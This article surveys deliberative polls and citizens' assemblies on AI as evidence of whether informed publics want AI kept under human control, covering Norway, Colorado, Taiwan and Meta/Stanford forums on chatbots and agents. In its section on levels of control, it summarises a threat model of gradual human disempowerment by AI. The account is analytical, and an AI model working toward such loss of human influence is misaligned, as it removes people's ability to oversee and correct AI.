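# Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls on AI as evidence about the wish for human control

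## Human control, structured deliberation and idealized reflection

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls show what ordinary people think about a public question after they have learned about it and discussed it. Organisers choose a group by lot, or so that it mirrors the population, give its members background material and time with experts, let them talk, and then ask what they want. Political scientists call such a group a mini-public. Decision-making by randomly chosen citizens goes back to ancient Athens, and Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, date its return to the 2010s. Since 2019, governments, universities and technology companies have run mini-publics on artificial intelligence, and the members have said much about how far humans should stay in control of it.

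Ordinary polls already seem to show that most people want AI kept under human control. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important that the government ensure AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

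Most respondents know little about AI. For Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, researchers gave US adults twelve statements about AI and asked which were accurate. The average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would produce on a true-or-false test. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. This raises the question of whether the eight in ten would still want humans in charge if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Nobody can observe that directly, but a mini-public is an attempt to observe a small part of it.

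### Four levels of human control

The phrase "under human control" in the AP-NORC question could mean at least four things.

The narrowest form of human control is approval of a single AI action. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user instead of only answering, has found a flight, must it ask the user before paying for it? Such cases are becoming routine. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the announcement of a forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal, anticipated agents conducting many kinds of transactions for their users. The user holds this kind of control, but using it takes time and means being interrupted.

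Level two is human review of decisions about people, such as whether a person must make the final ruling when a parole board uses software that predicts reoffending. In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) used four degrees of human involvement: AI alone, AI with human oversight, a human with AI assistance, and a human alone.

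At level three, the public has authority over AI development through its government. For example, a law might require companies to submit their most capable models for government review. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

At level four, humanity directs its own long-run future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose that control without any AI system rebelling. Suppose AI does most of the work and states are funded by taxes on AI profits. People still vote, but their governments no longer depend on their labour and have less reason to look after them. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be a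 permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

Support for human control at one level does not carry over to the next, partly because people can have control at one level without having it at another. In the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe, users could approve every purchase and judges could sign every parole ruling while humanity as a whole lost control of events. They stress that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough to prevent this. Conversely, a parliament fully in charge of AI could decide, after a long debate, to hand parole rulings to software, and could later take them back. A citizen who backed that decision would give up control at level two but keep it at levels three and four.

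People may also trust some holders of control much more than others. Someone who wants to approve every payment may not want a government agency to license AI models; Labow reported that 39% of US adults trusted neither major party to handle AI well. Answers also depend on the form of the question, even within one age group in the same survey. Among voters aged 18 to 34, the AI Policy Institute found 74% in favour of a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems but only 50% in favour of required review over voluntary review. On the off switch, respondents agreed or disagreed with a statement that mentioned no drawback and didn't specify who would hold the switch, whereas on review they had to choose between two policies. A figure for "human control" therefore means little unless the reader knows what level of control it refers to and what respondents had to give up.

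### From invitation to final answer

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the process. An interviewer gives a questionnaire to a random sample of people, then invites them to a weekend event. Those who accept receive briefing materials, and in the weeks before the event many start following news on the topic and discussing it at home. At the event, organisers assign participants at random to small groups, each with a trained moderator who encourages quiet members to speak and restrains talkative ones. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with opposing views, hears the answers in a full session, and returns to its discussion. At the end, each participant answers the first questionnaire again. Participants don't have to reach agreement, and the group issues no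 joint statement. Organisers can also run the event online, as in the Stanford forum on AI agents.

Organisers of a citizens' assembly send perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 invitations, Kyi and colleagues write, and then draw lots among the people who say yes so that the final group matches the population on traits like age, gender and income. Members first spend several sessions learning, and can often ask for further experts if they feel something is missing. Then they weigh options, draft recommendations and vote on them. The report goes to the public authority, sometimes with a minority report, and the authority replies. A citizens' jury follows the same steps with fewer people and in much less time. The names are unreliable, and Česnulaitytė had to reclassify five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a study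 for the OECD.

Online statement voting requires far less of participants. They open a web page, read short statements written by other people, and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements for later visitors to vote on. Software such as Polis then groups voters by their pattern of votes and identifies statements that several groups support. The process does not require a briefing, a conversation or a second round of questions, so these votes may be no more considered than answers to an ordinary poll.

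The averages below for the first three formats come from Česnulaitytė, whose data cover exercises that public authorities commissioned on all kinds of topics.

| Format | Average size | Average meeting time | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days | Individual answers before and after |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Detailed joint recommendations |
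| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Online statement voting | Varies widely | Often minutes | Votes on short statements |

Of these formats, only the deliberative poll measures change by design. The others record only members' final views. If 90% of an assembly votes that a human must review every refusal of a welfare benefit, the discussion may have persuaded them, or 90% may already have thought so. High agreement doesn't show which happened, and it is common. Kyi and colleagues cite research on mini-publics in which three-quarters of the proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. An assembly can also measure change if its organisers add questionnaires at the start and finish.

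Assembly members can write down a demand that no pollster had thought of, along with its conditions and reasons. This is an advantage over deliberative polls, because a poll's questions are fixed before anyone arrives.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls both aim at considered judgment, the opinion a person holds after learning about an issue and hearing the opposing arguments. It may be the same opinion the person started with. Someone who opposes automated parole rulings and then hears the best case for them has a considered judgment whether or not they change their mind.

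### How researchers separate deliberation from everything else

If organisers select people at random, with everyone in a country equally likely to be invited, a few hundred invitees will resemble the whole country fairly closely, and statisticians can estimate how far off they are likely to be. But invitees choose whether to accept. Fishkin and Luskin found that participants in their polls were generally older, better educated and more interested in the topic than those who stayed away, though not by much. A second lottery that balances the group by age and education partly corrects this, but it will not correct a surplus of people who already worry about AI unless the organisers have asked about that too.

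Briefing materials set out the main proposals with arguments for and against each, and a board of people with opposing interests usually checks them. These materials matter because people's answers depend heavily on which alternatives they are considering. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with safety and other rules, support for the same ban fell to 38%, with no deliberation between the two questions. A good briefing presents all three options together, because leaving one out can steer the group.

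News can also change participants' views during a deliberative poll. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares two waves of a survey, one from before the boom and one from after it. Across a range of decisions, the share of answers in favour of involving only humans rose from 18% to 26%. If participants in a deliberative poll had moved by the same eight points over that period, an organiser who looked only at them would have credited the discussion with a shift that happened without it.

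The remedy is a control group of people who answer the same questionnaires at about the same times but do not deliberate. In an invented example, 200 people attend a deliberative weekend on AI agents and another 200 stay at home. Everyone answers the question "Should an AI agent always ask before it spends your money?" a month before the event and again just after it. Between the two surveys, newspapers report that a faulty agent has emptied several bank accounts.

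| Answering yes | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Control group | 60% | 66% | +6 points |

The news seems to account for six of the ten points. Subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated deliberation effect of 10 − 6 = 4 points. With only 200 people in each group, a four-point gap could easily be luck, so researchers also test whether it is larger than chance would explain.

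Now suppose the participants had stayed at 60% while the control group still rose to 66%. The difference-in-differences would be 0 − 6 = −6 percentage points, which suggests that the weekend of deliberation stopped participants from reacting to the news as everyone else did. If we looked only at the participants, deliberation would seem to have had no effect.

The method assumes that, without the weekend of deliberation, the participants' views would have changed just as the control group's did. This assumption can fail, since people who agree to give up a weekend for AI may also follow AI news more closely. Fishkin and Luskin accordingly write of "(quasi) control groups". The result also does not show which part of the treatment caused any change in views, because they define the treatment as everything between recruitment and the final questionnaire, including arguments at home.

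### Idealized reflection

Idealized reflection is thinking under conditions no real person has, such as full information, ample time, and freedom from bias and pressure. Philosophers use several competing versions of it to distinguish what people say they want from what they would want if they understood things better. In a version well known in writing about AI, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes humanity's extrapolated wish as what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In its simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky also distinguished extrapolations by distance. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At a long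 distance, the present Fred could not understand the conclusion at all.

Promoters of deliberative polls make a similar but more modest claim. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* says the changes in opinion represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. On Yudkowsky's scale, a weekend of deliberation covers the short distance and perhaps the start of the medium one.

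What a result suggests about idealized reflection depends on whether people want human control as a means or as an end. Some may want a human in charge only because they expect the human to make fewer mistakes, and better information about error rates could change their minds. Others may want people to decide even if the decisions are less accurate. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 81% still wanted both AI and a human, and 3% wanted AI alone. That hints that people value something beyond accuracy, although respondents may not have believed the premise, and choosing both didn't require them to give anything up.

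If the demand for human control grows as people learn about AI and debate it, the demand probably did not depend on ignorance, and there is some reason to expect it to survive further reflection. That reason is limited, because further reflection could still move opinion the other way. A weaker demand would suggest that part of the original wish rested on factual mistakes or overlooked drawbacks. A fall from 80% to 70%, however, would still leave a large majority, so it would be odd to read it as the public changing its mind.

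A demand that stays the same after deliberation is the hardest result to interpret, because the wish may be robust or the briefing may have been too thin to test it. Knowledge questions and the other items on the questionnaire can help distinguish the two. If participants learned a lot and changed their minds on related proposals but not on this one, robustness is the more likely explanation. Ceiling effects also matter, since a demand that starts at 86%, as the off switch did in the AI Policy Institute's poll, has far more room to fall than to rise.

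## Deliberative polls on AI in public services and its regulation

In June and September 2022, 118 people in Norway met online to discuss whether public authorities should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting, and which prisoners get parole. By the end of the day, they were more in favour of all three uses than before. Arnesen, Broderstad, Fishkin and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*. The details of the study don't fully support the conclusion that people become less attached to human decision-makers once they learn about the alternative, although the result suggests this at face value.

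### The Norwegian poll of 2022

The three decisions differ a good deal in how much harm a mistake could do. *Enhancing public sector AI*, Arnesen's policy brief on the project, describes how officials make them now. Staff at NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, choose by hand which people on sick leave to invite to a "dialogue meeting" about returning to work. A model could help them choose by predicting how long each absence will last. If the prediction is wrong, someone attends an unnecessary meeting or misses a useful one. Case managers at the Directorate of Integration and Diversity assign refugees to municipalities, a choice that can shape a family's life for years. Other case managers assess prisoners for parole, where an error can keep a harmless person in prison or release a dangerous one. Some other countries use software that predicts reoffending, though Norway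 had not adopted it. Arnesen notes that such software is controversial.

The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the population register, and 207 took part, fewer than one in a hundred. Of these, 118 discussed AI and 89 served as the control group. According to Arnesen, the control group also deliberated, but about carbon capture and storage. This makes the comparison fairer, since everyone in it had agreed to give up a day. Five hours of polite discussion might also put people in an agreeable mood, or using well-made software might make them think better of software. The control group should have felt those effects too, so subtracting its change in views removes them.

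Arnesen and colleagues call the design experimental, although Arnesen's brief doesn't mention assigning participants to the two topics at random. The two groups do look randomly assigned. In the paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the researchers checked whether any of 18 variables, including age, county, education and political leaning, predicted which group a person was in. Only self-reported knowledge of AI did at the usual 5% threshold, and it was slightly higher in the AI group at the start. With 18 variables, random assignment would produce about one such difference by chance.

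The event followed the usual format of briefing, small groups and expert panel, but took place on Stanford's online platform, which uses an automated moderator instead of a person. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a system for groups of ideally 8 to 15 people that manages the speaking order and agenda and privately prompts quiet members to speak. Each Norwegian group chose two questions for the experts by majority vote, and a researcher asked the panel the two most popular overall. A second round followed on new discussion points.

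The lack of a human moderator probably made little difference to the results. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions.

Participants reported modest gains in knowledge. They rated their own knowledge on a five-point scale, reversed here from the supplement's table so that 5 means "very good knowledge". The average for AI rose from 2.39 to 2.78, while the controls stayed at about 2.15. Self-rated knowledge of how officials settle refugees rose from 2.07 to 2.56, and of how NAV selects people for meetings from 2.11 to 2.48. Even after the briefing, the discussions and the experts, the average participant claimed between "little" and "somewhat good" knowledge. The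 Rutgers survey showed that such self-ratings can be a poor guide to actual knowledge.

### Working out the effect

Participants rated each use of AI from 1 ("oppose very strongly") to 7 ("support very strongly"), with 4 meaning "neither oppose nor support". The averages below come from the supplement, and the last column shows the difference-in-differences effect.

| Use of AI | AI group, before → after | Control group, before → after | Effect |
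| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 → 5.22 (+0.95) | 4.19 → 4.26 (+0.07) | +0.88 |
| Inviting people on sick leave | 4.32 → 5.17 (+0.86) | 4.00 → 4.06 (+0.06) | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 → 4.49 (+0.90) | 3.49 → 3.42 (−0.07) | +0.97 |

For parole, to three decimal places, the sum is:

(4.487 − 3.583) − (3.424 − 3.494) = 0.904 − (−0.070) = 0.974

The controls hardly moved on any question, so news about AI between the two surveys can't explain the rise.

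Arnesen and colleagues also estimated the effects by regression. The figures differ slightly, apparently because the regression left out people who had skipped a question. The headings for refugees and parole seem to be swapped in the regression table. The column headed "Refugee" gives the control group a starting average of 3.53, which is close to the 3.49 for parole in the table of means and well below the 4.19 for refugees. With the headings swapped back, the estimated effects are 1.00 for parole, 0.94 for refugees and 0.85 for sick leave.

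The standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 0.4 to 1.6 for parole, 0.5 to 1.4 for refugees and 0.3 to 1.4 for sick leave. All three effects are clearly above zero, but the ranges overlap too much to conclude that deliberation had a larger effect in the parole case than in the other two.

An effect of one point is one step on the answer scale. The average answer on parole began between "oppose somewhat" and "neither" and ended about halfway between "neither" and "support somewhat". Individual answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 1.4 points), so many participants must still have opposed the idea. On refugees and sick leave, the average answer ended slightly above "support somewhat".

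The gap between the questions hardly changed: average support for AI in parole was 0.70 points lower than for AI in settling refugees before the event, and 0.74 points lower afterwards. If the extra reluctance about parole had come from ignorance of how the software works, some of it should have disappeared as people learned. Participants seem to have become less wary of AI in general, perhaps because they better understood what a prediction model does, but they still thought parole was a worse place to use it. Their view of parole seems the part of their opinion most likely to survive more reflection, though a single day is a weak test.

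### Whether participants wanted less human control

The survey had no question about who should make the final decision. Its questions on refugees and parole were about the authorities "opening up" the use of AI "when deciding", and its question on sick leave was whether NAV "should be open to using" AI. The parole wording covers both a case manager who reads a predicted risk of reoffending and then makes up her own mind, and a computer that grants or refuses parole by itself.

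*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, and the Norwegian questions combined the three that include any AI. A participant could have gone from opposing AI in parole decisions to supporting it by moving only from a human alone to a human with AI assistance, while insisting throughout that a person must make the ruling. The Rutgers finding that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide parole without supervision is therefore compatible with the Norwegian one.

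That single step still matters for human control, because a case manager with many files and a close deadline may start following the software's prediction without much thought, which would make the human ruling a formality. The scores don't show whether participants who backed "opening up" considered this.

Later work by the same research project, fAIrgov, gives some idea of what Norwegians want from the humans who remain involved when public services use AI. The project's conference page, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* ("Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), summarises survey experiments in which Johannesson and Arnesen told some respondents that caseworkers use AI as a support tool. Those respondents tended to care less about a caseworker's technical expertise, and in some cases cared more about having a caseworker similar to themselves.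 Johannesson and Arnesen interpret this as a greater emphasis on empathy and shared experience. In another experiment, with 4,569 participants, König and Arnesen described a teacher who uses AI to help assess students and an official who uses it to allocate money among schools. Respondents thought both were less warm and less competent for using AI, and the effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with the public directly.

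Respondents in these experiments did not deliberate, so their answers are ordinary survey opinion. The answers still suggest that people want a human in public services for reasons other than accuracy. If so, a briefing on how accurately AI makes predictions could raise support for using it without reducing the wish for a human caseworker.

### How far the Norwegian result travels

Participants were better educated than the country as a whole. In the supplement, 61% of them had higher education, compared with 36% of those who were invited but didn't take part. They were also more likely to have voted in 2021 (81% against 69%) and less likely to be over 70 (9% against 16%), but were close to the population in gender, income and place of birth. Arnesen and colleagues reweighted the answers by age, gender and county and got practically the same effects, but they did not reweight by education.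 Graduates made up about 63% of each of the two groups, so the comparison between them still holds. However, a group with fewer graduates might not have changed its opinions as much. Graduates may get more out of written briefing materials, or find it easier to picture themselves as the official who uses the system than as the person it assesses.

Both events also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Participants were considering models that predict the length of an illness or the chance of a new offence, and few of them would have had a conversation with an AI system. It isn't obvious whether people would be more or less accepting of AI now. According to fAIrgov, which has tracked Norwegian opinion since 2018, knowledge of AI and support for its use in the public sector have grown together. But *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compared two survey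 waves and found that more people wanted only humans involved in the later one. Participants in a repeat of the Norwegian poll today would start with different opinions and might learn less from it.

Arnesen and colleagues present their result as experimental support for earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI also favoured it more. Another fAIrgov survey, of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators, shows why the experiment was needed. Administrators claimed the most knowledge and gave the most support to using AI to decide where refugees settle, while citizens claimed the least knowledge and were the most sceptical. Knowledge might explain the difference, but so might the fact that AI could reduce administrators' workload and wouldn't decide where they themselves live. The deliberative poll avoids this problem by comparing members of the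 public with one another, though it can't show which part of the process changed their minds.

The poll is decent evidence against the view that informed citizens will want AI kept out of public decisions altogether, but it offers almost no evidence on whether they would let AI make those decisions without a human.

### A national poll on Colorado's AI law

A poll that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 came closer to the question of who decides. According to the Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the poll brought together 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from the Colorado AI Act of 2024, one of the first broad state laws on AI. The topics included AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties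 of developers, who make the systems, and of deployers, who use them on people. As in Norway, the poll covered predictive software that helps make decisions about individuals, not generative AI.

The act let software make decisions and gave people rights afterwards, rather than requiring a human to make each decision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, when a high-risk system made an adverse decision about someone, such as refusing them a tenancy, the deployer had to give a statement of reasons, let the person correct the data, and allow an appeal for human review "if feasible". The digital-rights group EFF adds that the statement had to cover how much the system had contributed to the decision and what kinds of data it had used. Developers had to warn deployers about known or reasonably foreseeable discriminatory harms.

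Having people review only the decisions that somebody appeals takes far less time than having them rule on every case. But people must notice that something went wrong and be willing to contest it, and a company that handles a million applications a year might argue that human review isn't feasible. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that individuals could not sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general could enforce it. A person's access to a human reviewer therefore depended partly on whether the attorney general chose to act. This is one way that human review of decisions about people (level two) can depend on public authority over AI (level three).

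A poll on these proposals can record an opinion that the Norwegian questions could not. Someone might accept software that screens rental applications but insist on the right to appeal to a human. If briefing and discussion raised support for both, people would be asking for a human at the end of the process instead of the start, and it would be wrong to describe that as a weaker demand for human control.

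The Lab's project page describes the design but gives no before-and-after figures on human review, appeals or developers' duties. The sample sizes also limit what such figures could show. On a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, the final answers of the Colorado participants and their controls would have to differ by around 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the national groups, the threshold is around 9 points. Both thresholds assume simple random samples, and comparing each person's answers before and after can lower them if most people's opinions are stable. The Colorado group could reveal a very large shift, but a typical shift of five or ten points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

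In August 2025, state legislators had already postponed the law that the participants were discussing, after technology companies complained about its cost and its effect on innovation (StateScoop, *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*). In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a lighter one centred on disclosure (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough*, 2026).

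The old and new laws also differ on when software counts as part of a decision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the 2024 act covered any AI output that assisted with an important decision and could change the result. Under the new law, the output must affect the result. Human review does not automatically exempt a system from the new law, whereas California's privacy rules exempt systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review. Legislators thus disagree about how much protection a human reviewer provides, and a future poll could ask participants about this directly.

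### Taiwan's poll on AI and false information

In Taiwan the decisions were about content, such as whether a video is a deepfake. The country had a wave of deepfake scams in early 2024. According to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers to ask what should be done. Tang says thousands of people volunteered for an online assembly, and the organisers chose 447 to mirror the population by traits such as gender, occupation and place of residence. If people with strong feelings about deepfakes were more likely to volunteer, balancing those traits would not have corrected for it.

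The participants met on the Stanford platform on 23 March 2024. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists false information, deepfakes and forged media among the problems they considered. The discussion started from the premise that AI would help deal with these problems, since nobody can check every post by hand. Participants debated who should answer for the results, particularly whether to rely on large platforms to regulate themselves or to strengthen government oversight.

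In *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the official results from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 85.3% of participants agreed after deliberating that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity and for identifying the risks of generative AI. And 85.5% agreed that the government should impose substantial fines on platforms that damage information integrity by misusing AI. This is a level-three demand, for public authority over companies that use AI, and it is compatible with letting software do the sorting.

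Both majorities had shrunk slightly during the event, by 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points, from about 88% and 90%. Support that high has little room to rise, and hearing the case for self-regulation may have led a few people to reconsider. Changes this small could also be due to chance or to that month's news about scams, unless a control group's views stayed the same.

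## Deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents run with technology companies

The polls in Norway, Colorado and Taiwan dealt with AI that governments use or regulate. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also run polls with technology companies about products that people choose to use, covering chatbots in 2023 and AI agents in 2024 and 2025. Most questions concern control at level one, such as whether a chatbot may draw on old conversations without telling the user, or whether an agent may finish a task without asking. In nearly every country, participants had a better opinion of AI afterwards, but they still wanted to know what it was doing and to have a say in it.

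### Chatbots in October 2023

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, organised the 2023 poll with the Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. It consisted of separate polls in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 4,000 members of its online panels in each country and asked whether they would join a series of online discussions. The organisers assigned some of those who said yes to the event and the rest to a control group. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part over a weekend and that 1,108 people in the control group answered both questionnaires. Participants met in groups of about ten to discuss 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users.

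The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, from 56.4% to 61.0% in Germany, from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, and from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) explains in a later report that the measure combines three questions about a person's everyday life, work and personal life, so someone could count as positive and still think AI was bad for society.

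Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the proposals but not on this measure, so news about AI or hands-on experience could account for some of the rise. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot went from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two questionnaires, and some of the new users may have liked what they tried.

Participants also learned about AI's faults. In Spain, where enthusiasm grew most, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 52.6% to 63.9%, and agreement that they raise concerns about privacy and data security rose from 66.2% to 73.6%. A briefing that only promoted chatbots would probably not have had this effect.

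Participants rated most of the proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly support"). The table gives the share in favour after deliberation for the proposals closest to human control, with the difference-in-differences effect on the average rating in brackets. An asterisk marks effects that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
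| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 30% (−1.15*) | 25% (−0.46) | 38% (−0.49*) | 34% (−0.60*) |
| use past conversations if the user knows | 78% (+0.05) | 74% (−0.39) | 84% (+0.90*) | 75% (0.00) |
| use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 83% (+0.57*) | 81% (+0.33) | 88% (+0.99*) | 78% (+0.51*) |
| use online activity with the user's permission | 83% (+0.22) | 58% (+0.12) | 80% (+0.27) | 71% (+0.23) |
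| be as humanlike as possible even if the user doesn't know | 24% (−0.52*) | 15% (−0.19) | 19% (−0.23) | 19% (−0.42) |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63% (+0.24) | 58% (+0.30) | 62% (+0.70*) | 52% (−0.30) |

Deliberation had its most consistent effect on views about chatbot secrecy. Before the event, 43.7% of American participants were willing to let a chatbot use past conversations without telling the user, and afterwards 34.0% were. Support also fell in the control group, which did not deliberate, perhaps because the questionnaire had made its members think about privacy. The participants' average rating fell by 0.965 points and the control group's by 0.368, more than a third as much, so the estimated effect of deliberation was a fall of about 0.60 points.

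Before deliberating, most people accepted a chatbot that used past conversations and told users so, and deliberation raised its ratings only in Spain. Ratings for a version that also let users see and delete their history rose in three of the four countries. Participants seem to have learned to value being able to delete their history more than being told that the chatbot uses it.

German participants lowered their rating of a chatbot that imitates a human without the user's knowledge by 0.69 points, but the discussion itself may have had little to do with the change. The German controls lowered theirs by 0.50, and the remaining 0.19 could easily be chance. Germans disliked the idea both before and after the event, and without the controls, the lower rating could be mistaken for an effect of the discussion.

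Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on all 36 proposals in each of four countries, making 144 comparisons. They found 30 significant differences, where chance alone would produce about seven. Most of the effects are therefore probably real, although nobody can say which of the weaker ones arose by chance. Only four of the significant differences were in the United States, and two of those were on proposals about past conversations.

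On one kind of control, participants became less demanding. The organisers asked how often a chatbot should remind users that it is a chatbot. Before the event, 33.6% of Americans wanted a reminder with every answer, and afterwards only 19% did. In Spain the share fell from 21.6% to 6%. Participants moved towards occasional reminders or a single notice at registration, and in no country did more than 5% end up thinking that chatbots needn't tell users at all. They apparently decided that constant reminders were a nuisance while keeping the principle behind them. (American participants had started out wanting more frequent reminders than the controls did, so part of their shift may be a drift back towards the average.)

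More than 70% of participants in every country thought chatbots should stick to friendly companionship and avoid romantic relationships. Brazil was the only country where a majority agreed that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they liked within the law. Many people evidently wanted control over their own data and also wanted someone else to set limits on what users could do.

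### AI agents in October 2024

A year later, Meta and the Lab held a deliberative poll on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. It had 887 participants, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, and 1,033 controls. The 19 proposals were about how proactive and personal an agent should be. A proactive agent might suggest a restaurant, or start booking one, before the user asks.

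Enthusiasm for AI grew by more than it had in 2023. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's later report, the share who saw a positive impact from AI on their lives rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, from 76.0% to 87.8% in Turkey, from 71.3% to 83.1% in India and from 75.5% to 83.9% in Saudi Arabia. South Africa was the exception, with a change from 62.7% to 63.8%. These are changes among participants alone, but the South African result suggests that a weekend on the Stanford platform doesn't automatically make people keener on AI.

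CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the Lab, reports that fewer participants agreed after deliberating that more proactive agents are intrusive. The same participants still wanted control, and they minded being left out more than they minded an agent taking the initiative. They preferred to actively choose what an agent remembers, instead of having it remember by default or ask them only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and they were less comfortable with an agent that completed tasks on its own if they couldn't see what it was doing.

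Many participants wanted these controls and also approved of agents that remember by default. Tsoi's *Comparing African Voices on AI* reports that 90.9% of participants in Nigeria wanted users to be able to choose and update what an agent remembers, while 82.8% approved of an agent that remembered by default. In South Africa, 58.1% approved of memory by default. In Nigeria, 92% also agreed that autonomous agents would save users time, so they understood what they might lose by insisting on a say.

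The organisers' summaries differ on how firmly participants' support for agents remembering conversations depended on transparency and user controls. In its release of the results, the Lab says participants supported memory "especially if" these were in place, while Meta says on its page "as long as" they were. The Nigerian figures fit "especially if" better, because most Nigerian participants would have accepted memory by default and liked it more when they could adjust it. Users might also be able to switch off default memory, which would further narrow the gap between the two options.

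### The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025

By late 2025, agents were starting to handle money and personal records, and Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined the next poll. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on where agents should be used and with what safeguards. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In the discussions, they were more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring agents to get approval before finalising an action.

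Final approval is therefore a reason to delegate. Someone who would refuse to let an agent move money might agree if it prepared the transfer and waited for their approval. However, the Lab's account gives the direction of opinion without percentages, so readers can't tell whether this safeguard raised support for financial agents from, say, 20% to 40%, which would still be a minority, or from 40% to 80%.

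Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that fit their culture, provided the agent asked them about it rather than guessing from their language or location. Alice Siu, the Lab's associate director, announced another forum for 2026 with more companies and a wider agenda.

In the same month, Meta and the Lab held a separate poll on AI glasses, which can see and record what the wearer sees. The organisers offered participants three arrangements, and the published figures for the 319 Americans show more precisely what kind of control people wanted.

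| Who decides what the glasses capture | In favour before | In favour after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The glasses, without involving the wearer | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| The glasses choose, but interrupt to ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| The wearer, who directs each capture | 72.5% | 85.5% |

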